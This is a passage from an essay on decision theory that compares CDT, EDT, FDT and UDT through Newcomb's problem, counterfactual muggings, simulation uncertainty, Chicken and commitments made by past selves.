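Neal thinks Alice should take the $1,000. If people like her are paired at random, those who send the million end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who don't, because both groups are equally likely to be paired with a sender. Senders might do better if people were paired within groups and some groups cooperated more than others, but Alice can't choose her group. Neal attributes any remaining discomfort to a moral objection to people who care only about money. His argument is fairly convincing for embezzlers who merely resemble each other, but much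 less so for Carlsmith's twins, because if one twin sends the million, the other is certain to send it too.

### The person and the procedure

Nate Soares, who proposed FDT with Eliezer Yudkowsky, sent Carlsmith notes on his essay. He thinks controlling a distant twin seems magical mainly because we use "you" for only one of the bodies. If two bodies contain exactly the same mind in the same situation, he would say that both are you, so it is no surprise that both move when you act.

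Most predictors wouldn't need a copy of the whole person, though. Soares imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who can easily predict whether you will take one box but not what you would draw on a whiteboard, because she has run only the part of you that makes simple decisions. Soares therefore holds that his decision procedure controls what happens after each place where it runs, which may include places in his past, but that he as a whole person doesn't control the past.

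He compares this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1,331 and bets on the result. Later, the other checks whether 1,331 is prime, which involves the same division. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet.

If Soares is right, Omicron's copy may have no more feelings than a calculator, so there may be nobody for the present self to value. Under FDT, the agent still takes the copy's output into account.

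Carlsmith asked whether a person controls the output of his own procedure. Soares answered that the procedure controls *him*, but allowed that much more of a person is involved in the decision when she is still unsure about Newcomb's problem. A reader of the notes pointed out that if Omicron can work out what each decision theory recommends but can't tell which theory an undecided person will adopt, that person gains nothing from Omicron by adopting one that takes one box. The link to the past is therefore strongest for people who have already mostly settled how they will decide.

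A calculation by Neal also suggests some caution about treating copies as a single person. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations of you and goes by the majority, and you and the simulations can all choose at random. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. Neal concludes that real and simulated participants are not one person who must always make the same choice. Soares could reply that they still share the procedure that sets the probability. But then you share a policy with your copies, and you may still act differently from them.

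Soares also applies his view to the traveller who has reached town. If the driver predicts perfectly, nobody gets to town and then keeps the money. Soares therefore thinks that when the traveller imagines refusing to pay, he should imagine dying in the desert. On this view, the traveller who pays isn't giving up $1,000 he could have kept. Soares accepts that a critic could call this a false account of what would happen if the traveller refused. The criticism is serious, because the traveller is already at the cash machine.

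Even if Soares is right about the traveller, the argument doesn't apply to the counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 on tails whether or not it expects the agent to pay, so refusing is consistent with everything she has seen. If her choice controls anything, it controls what would have happened on heads, and she still needs a reason to care about that.

### Could you be the earlier copy?

The agent's choice can affect the prediction even if she has no control over the past. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation, and then her choice has an ordinary causal effect on what the predictor does. Neal argued this in an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

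Suppose a participant in Newcomb's problem thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation. Taking one box gains the real participant $1 million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is the real participant. The expected advantage of taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same figure. So even a follower of CDT takes one box, provided that the simulation cares what the real participant gets.

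The same approach works for the mugging. Omega needs to know what the agent would do on hearing "tails". If the coin lands tails, it can just ask her, so suppose it runs a simulation of her only if the coin lands heads. Then exactly one version of her hears "tails", the simulation if the coin landed heads and the real person if it landed tails, so even odds on which one she is seem reasonable.

If she is the simulation, paying gets her real self $10,000 and costs nothing, because the $100 isn't real. If she is the real person, paying costs her $100. Let a dollar for the real self matter to the simulation c times as much as a dollar of her own would. Under CDT, she should pay when

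0.5 × 10,000c > 0.5 × 100, that is, when c > 1 per cent.

This is the same threshold as for someone who accepts that her choice determines what her counterfactual self receives. But here the $10,000 would go to an actual person, and the agent's choice would cause the payment. When c is 0, paying gains her nothing if she is the simulation and loses her $100 if she is real. She therefore refuses unless she is certain that she is the simulation.

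The decision here depends on how much the earlier copy, the simulation, cares about the later self. Caring about how the simulation fares wouldn't change the decision, because the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off whatever it chooses. The agent has to decide how much the simulation would care about the real person without knowing which of them she is.

*Disentangling four motivations* points out that this reasoning doesn't quite fit the original story. Omega is supposed to be honest, but the simulation hears that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Someone certain that Omega never lies, even to simulations, could conclude that she isn't a simulation.

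### Why would a simulation care?

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real participant, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and the simulation can never be sure it isn't the real one. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because each of us changes from minute to minute. Someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would therefore have no reason to care about her own future.

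But an egoist can care about whoever continues her life without caring about everyone who resembles her. The real participant doesn't continue the simulation's life, any more than Lefty continues Righty's. Carlsmith finds this kind of selfishness consistent, and adds that decision theorists don't usually object to what an agent wants. Neal's 2006 paper mentions a case that avoids the problem. The participant always meant to give the money to charity, so she wants the real payment made whether or not she is the simulation.

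Cooper and colleagues ask how far uncertainty about being a simulation can bring CDT into line with the best policy chosen in advance. In one example, a predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates her on tails, and fills the opaque box at random on heads. The chance that she is a simulation is a quarter or a third, depending on how she counts the copies, and either is enough to make CDT recommend one box. They prove that a similar approach can be used whenever the predictions vary smoothly with the agent's policy. The best advance policy is then always among those CDT permits, though CDT may permit others. But they give the agent the same utility function wherever she finds herself, so their results assume the concern that Neal has to argue for.

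### Different goals and unknown purposes

A predictor's simulation of an agent may not need to share the agent's goals. In an example from *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, you want paperclips, and Omega simulates a version of you that wants staplers. Omega can still learn how someone who decides the way you do responds to the mugging, but neither version has any reason to benefit the other.

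This is mainly a problem for CDT. Suppose Newcomb's boxes contained paperclips. A CDT follower who suspected that any simulation in her position was working for a stapler-lover would ignore that possibility and take both boxes. A follower of EDT could still take just one box, because her choice would be good evidence of what the stapler-loving simulation had chosen for her.

The same piece notes that detailed simulations take a lot of computing power, especially simulations of a very capable agent such as a superintelligence, and that a rougher simulation might choose differently from the original. Roughness also makes it easier for the agent to tell that she is real, because remembering more detail than a rough simulation would contain lowers q, the chance that she is simulated. In the mugging, she should pay only if c is above (1 − q)/100q. This threshold is 1 per cent if q is 50 per cent,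 and 9 per cent if q is 10 per cent. If q is below about 1 per cent, she should refuse even if she cares about her real self as much as about herself.

She would also have to guess why anyone was simulating her. Neal says in a note that in practice a major worry would be that there might be no real participant and no real money, but he sets this aside. If only a tenth of the simulations she might be in would lead to a real $10,000, and the rest to nothing, the threshold at even odds would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Someone else might be running simulations to reward people who refuse. She would then face the same problem as with No-mega, because her answer would depend on which simulators she thought were more common.

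Carlsmith has a further reason to think that none of this rescues CDT. Suppose you have a blue hat and your twin has a red one, so you know which of you is which, and neither of you is a simulation of the other. Under CDT, you should still take the $1,000, but Carlsmith still thinks you should send the million.

### Is it a disagreement about values?

In a comment on *Can you control the past?*, Nesov suggests that we can think of a CDT agent as *not caring* about anything outside its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal sent now could reach. As time passes, more events fall outside that region, and the agent loses the part of its values that concerned them.

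Nesov was responding to a point about CDT followers who change how they decide. An agent that rewrites itself today will take one box only if the predictor examines it after the change. If the predictor examined it yesterday, the agent will still take both boxes, even if the predictor foresaw the change. In his reading, the rewrite stops the agent from losing more of its values but doesn't restore those it has already lost.

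This describes fairly well which bargains a CDT follower will accept, but it seems wrong about what she cares about. She would be delighted to hear that her twin had sent the million. Dougherty's surgery patient is an even clearer case. She can follow CDT whether or not she minds Tuesday's pain enough to refuse the second pill, so her theory of choice doesn't determine how much she cares about the past.

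Values explain some of the disagreement. The table compares a selfish EDT follower with a CDT follower who cares somewhat about the other copy. In the last two rows, the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation.

| Problem | EDT follower who cares only about herself | Concern a CDT follower needs for the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Sends the million | 0.1% |
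| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses to pay | 1% |

Two people facing the mugging could agree about what their choices control and still act differently because only one of them cares about the person who would get the $10,000. Equally selfish people could also act differently in the twins case if only one of them thinks her choice is evidence about her twin's.

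If someone sends her twin the million, we can't tell from that alone whether she accepts the link or cares about the twin. We could find out by telling her that a fault has made her twin choose at random. A selfish person who had relied on the link would then take the $1,000, while someone who cared enough about her twin would still send the million.

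## Which past self deserves deference, and how far back?

In the counterfactual mugging, the self who favours paying is the one from this morning, who didn't yet know how the coin would land. But the victim also has a past self from a minute ago, who had just heard that it landed tails and would have kept the $100. She can't defer to her past self without first deciding which one. Earlier selves knew less, and the policies they favoured will more often look bad to her now. If she goes back far enough, her past self is a child who couldn't have understood the question.

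### Dating a commitment

Deferring to a past self is easiest when that self had already considered the problem. Suppose the victim read about Omega on Sunday, worked out that a policy of paying was worth $4,950, and resolved to pay. She knows which past self's beliefs to use and what that self decided, so the only remaining question is whether a resolution can bind her.

An agent can't do this for every problem she might meet, but she could make the kind of general commitment that Schmied proposes. *Disentangling four motivations* ties such a commitment to the day she makes it. If she followed theory X until then, she becomes what the paper calls "Son of X".

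Whether the commitment requires her to pay depends on what she believed when she made it, not on when Omega tossed the coin. Suppose she makes it on Tuesday. If she learns on Wednesday that the coin landed tails, she should pay, because on Tuesday she thought heads and tails equally likely. If she had already heard the result on Monday, committing to pay would only have lost her $100, so she should refuse.

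The date of Omega's prediction matters if she followed CDT when she made the commitment. Suppose Omega made its prediction on Monday, she makes her commitment on Tuesday, and she learns the result on Wednesday. Nothing she does on Tuesday can change the prediction. Promising to pay gives her an even chance of losing $100 and no chance of causing a prize, so it is worth −$50 and she leaves it out of her commitment. If she followed EDT, her promise is evidence about Monday's prediction. She includes it if it raises the probability that Omega predicted payment by more than one percentage point, the same threshold as in the original mugging.

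| Omega predicts | She learns the result | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | Refuses | Pays if d is above 1 point |
| Wednesday | Wednesday | Pays | Pays |
| Either day | Monday | Refuses | Refuses |

Two people could make the same commitment in the same words on the same day and later act differently, because they had different beliefs when they made it about what a promise can achieve.

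Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because before they made the commitment, nobody was predicting them closely enough to foresee which of two very similar rules they would adopt. That seems right for people, though a predictor could do this more easily with a computer program that someone had copied beforehand.

Schmied also thinks a general commitment can handle problems that good habits and plans miss, because people form habits and plans with particular situations in mind. But the victim then has to work out what Tuesday's self would have wanted in a situation it never imagined, and Schmied leaves the details for later.

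### Caught without a commitment

If Omega arrives before she has made any commitment, making one then gives her no reason to pay. She might still pay for the sake of a counterfactual self, or because she suspects she is a simulation, but neither reason requires deferring to a past self.

She might instead backdate the commitment. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni said that someone who becomes updateless should use the beliefs they have when they make the change. Wei Dai replied with the case of a man who isn't yet sure whether to become updateless, but resolves that if he ever does, he will use today's beliefs, not the ones he has by then. When the time comes, he could reflect that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution about his beliefs at that age if he had heard of the idea. It was a historical accident that he hadn't, so he might act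 as if he had made the resolution then.

DiGiovanni answered that there is no mistake to correct. A hypothetical predecessor might have preferred a different policy, but that isn't DiGiovanni's own perspective, and no such predecessor bound him to anything. Another reader asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have been able to lock itself in forever.

I think Dai's question works better as a warning about backdating than as a reason to do it. If a commitment nobody made can bind the man, he has no reason to stop at fifteen rather than ten. A commitment he actually made at least has a date, though someone could still ask why he didn't make it sooner.

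### Before there was anyone

Suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed heads. You have known that the sky is blue for about as long as you have known anything. It seems that none of your past selves would have wanted to commit to paying, because none was unsure about the result.

But you may still have been ignorant in a way that matters, because this morning you didn't know whether Omega would ask people with a blue sky for money or reward them. If both seemed equally likely, you would have favoured a policy of paying when asked, provided that Omega would have rewarded you for it. If we rule this out by supposing that everyone has always known the terms of the deal as well as the colour of the sky, then someone who wants to pay out of deference has to defer to a standpoint that no human has ever occupied.

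One argument for doing this starts with a case in which your choice affects whether anyone gets to make it. Omega kidnapped you and some friends in 2014, wakes you in 2100, and hands you a button. If you press it, Omega will torture all of you to death, and if you don't, you can live more or less normal lives. Omega gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has wiped itself out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, it would have woken you without a button.

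Suppose you initially gave humanity an even chance of flourishing, and Omega's predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. If you update on having the button and treat your choice as evidence, there is a 99 per cent chance that humanity has flourished if you press it, and a 99 per cent chance that humanity is extinct if you don't. So if you care enough about humanity, you press the button and accept the torture.

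This seems absurd, because pressing the button does nothing for humanity. Before you know whether you will get a button, a policy of pressing gives you an even chance of being tortured, while a policy of not pressing spares you the torture. Humanity's chances are one half either way. The supposed lesson is that updating fails when your choice can affect whether anyone exists to make your observations, so you should choose policies from a standpoint that doesn't take your own existence for granted.

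The argument then concludes that you should pay even though you see a blue sky. If the coin had landed heads, people with a blue sky would have been merely possible, but Omega's forecast of what they would do would still have decided who got the money. If merely possible people infer from their experiences that they must exist, and refuse to pay for that reason, real people lose out. You reason just as they do, so you can't make this inference without them making it too.

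The button case looks to me like better evidence against EDT than against updating. A follower of CDT can update on having the button, see that pressing it can't save anyone, and leave it alone. DiGiovanni, who favours EDT, admits that its recommendations in cases like this are counterintuitive, but thinks they are no worse than others that EDT's defenders already accept. Besides, your 2014 self would have wanted you not to press, and deferring to that self gives the right answer without going back to before you existed.

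DiGiovanni has a stronger objection to the blue-sky mugging, where there is no such person. He accepts that an earlier self can have good reason to bind a later one. But he was never someone who "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist", so no earlier self could have made the commitment that people ask him to honour.

The objection rules out defending payment under the blue sky by appealing to loyalty, gratitude or respect for old wishes, since these attitudes require somebody to be loyal or grateful to. It doesn't refute UDT, which requires a prior but not a person who once held it.

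Dai was still uneasy. He expected many agents to make themselves updateless when they could, so most later agents would descend from ones that had. He thought it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents would have predecessors who bound them to be updateless, and he has none, so it isn't surprising that different behaviour is best for him.

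### A digit of pi

In the blue-sky case, the sky could at least have been green. Now suppose Omega looks up the trillionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. It tells you that the digit is even and asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay when told "even".

This morning you had no idea what the digit was. Given that self's beliefs, a policy of paying was worth $4,950, as in the original mugging. If you made a general commitment on Tuesday, you should pay, as long as you use the beliefs about mathematics you had then.

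With a coin, deferring to a past self and caring about a counterfactual self can lead to the same behaviour, but with the digit they lead to different behaviour. If the digit is even, there is no possible world in which it is odd and a version of you receives $10,000, so there is no counterfactual self to benefit. This holds even if every possible world is real. *Disentangling four motivations* considers it nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about worlds where the digit is different.

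You could bring back a counterfactual self by supposing that Omega decided at random whether even or odd digits would cost you money. In another possible world, the digit is still even but even digits win, and you might care about the version of you who gets the prize there. But this is just the original mugging with Omega's random decision in place of the coin. If Omega was always going to ask for money on even digits, that version of you is impossible too.

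The choice of past self also matters here. Paying seems less reasonable if Omega uses the first digit of pi after the decimal point, which is 1. Most adults learned that digit at school, so they would have to defer to themselves as children. A past self who didn't yet know that two and two make four probably had no ranking of policies to defer to.

### Two drivers with early commitments

So far, the past self has only been ignorant, but it could also have been badly mistaken. Martín Soto (2024) illustrates this problem with the game of Chicken in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can drive on or swerve. Using payoffs from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a driver loses nothing if only the other swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and 10 if they crash.

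A driver who waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly will never crash. But someone who knows this about her can drive on and make her swerve. She may therefore want to commit to driving on before she learns anything about the other driver. With these payoffs, committing is better than swerving if she thinks the other driver is more than 90 per cent likely to give way. If both drivers start out believing this about each other, both commit and they crash.

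Soto concludes that an agent whose actions depend more on what it learns can respond better to the facts but is also easier to exploit. He was writing about superintelligent AIs, which some people expect to avoid conflict by being updateless. He doubts they will, because they might start with different beliefs and commit themselves before learning enough about each other.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. He said learning, for such an agent, just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his question was whether the past self would have wanted the action to depend on the information at all. Past selves with different beliefs will give different answers, and no rule settles the question without relying on some of those beliefs.

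Yudkowsky is right that being updateless doesn't require ignorance, since a driver who has committed to a policy can still see the other car coming. But she still responds the way her mistaken past self wanted, so seeing the car doesn't correct the mistake.

One of Soto's readers proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. You would then pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when it uses pi. Thinking harder would never leave you worse off by your own standards, and the reader accepted losing some money in muggings that depend on mathematics. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might still try to gain by committing before thinking things through. The second objection seems more serious, because a driver who thinks carefully can still meet one who committed without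 doing so.

### Lizards and a weekly mugging

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives a stranger example of a bad prior. Suppose your past self thought you might end up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If your past self gave Lizard World a probability of one half, refusing is the better policy whenever the lizards' reward is above $4,950. At a probability of 1 per cent, the reward would have to be above about $490,000. An agent that follows UDT with this prior still refuses to pay Omega, even after living on Earth for fifty years without meeting any such lizards.

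It can be reasonable to start with such a prior, because an agent needs to consider a wide range of possibilities to learn which world it is in, and some of them will be odd. Demski points out that we usually describe the mugging as if the agent's prior contained only Omega and a fair coin.

He also imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week it predicted you would pay. By your original beliefs, paying in the hundredth week is as good a policy as paying in the first, so under UDT, you should keep paying forever. Many people who would pay once would feel foolish long before the hundredth week.

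Demski considers a principle he calls *Eventual Learning*. You act on the beliefs of a past self, but you use a later past self as time passes, so that you eventually take account of everything you have learned. For example, you might always defer to yourself as you were a year ago. You would then pay Omega for 52 weeks, at a total cost of $5,200, and stop once the self from a year ago knew that the coin had landed tails. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, you would keep paying, because the self from a year ago would never know the latest result. The lizards would also lose their influence once that self had enough evidence that it lived on Earth.

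A fixed lag of a year is arbitrary, and Demski doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality. An agent with this rule might also want to replace it with one that never updates. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would want to keep UDT. In 2025, he and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, which weakens that reply. His other reply, which doesn't depend on such proofs, is that an agent has good reason to follow its prior only if it trusts that prior, and people are still working out which prior to trust.

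Demski illustrates this with humans who want an AI to act on their prior. They have narrowed it down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, and acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous by the standards of the right one. They would want the AI to find out which prior is theirs and then use it. Demski thinks we should treat ourselves the same way.

### Being open-minded about the past

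Macé and colleagues consider a past self that failed to think of a possibility. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first and foresees how she will respond. She assumes the predictor will swerve if it foresees her driving on, so she commits to driving on whatever happens. To her surprise, the predictor drives on. She then thinks for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

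If Alice is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her old policy and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it. Judged from the start, always driving on has an expected loss of 10p, and swerving if the predictor drives on has a loss of 1, so she swerves if p is above 10 per cent. She still chooses the policy that was best in advance, but as judged by a corrected version of her earlier beliefs.

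An open-minded Alice can be exploited. A sane predictor may foresee that driving on will make her think of crazy predictors, and drive on for that reason. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the predictor swerve and lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best in advance and safe from this exploitation, and they prefer the policy that is best in advance. Their preference seems sensible if p is 20 per cent, since the closed-minded policy then has an expected loss of 2.

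A reply in the online discussion of their proposal calls this "an attractive form of deference", because Alice knows when she commits that she hasn't thought of everything. As I understand it, the earlier Alice defers by letting the later one add possibilities she missed, and the later Alice defers by following the policy the earlier one would have chosen had she known of them.

That gives the later Alice some power over what her past self is supposed to have believed. She can't use it to avoid every unwelcome policy. Hearing that a coin landed tails, for example, doesn't make her aware of a new possibility, because she already knew it might. But someone who meets Omega and then thinks of No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing, has to decide what probability her past self should have given each. If she settles on more than about one third for No-mega, she keeps her $100. Macé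 and colleagues mention principles she might use, such as giving simpler hypotheses more weight, but don't commit to one. Two equally open-minded people could therefore disagree about whether to pay Omega.
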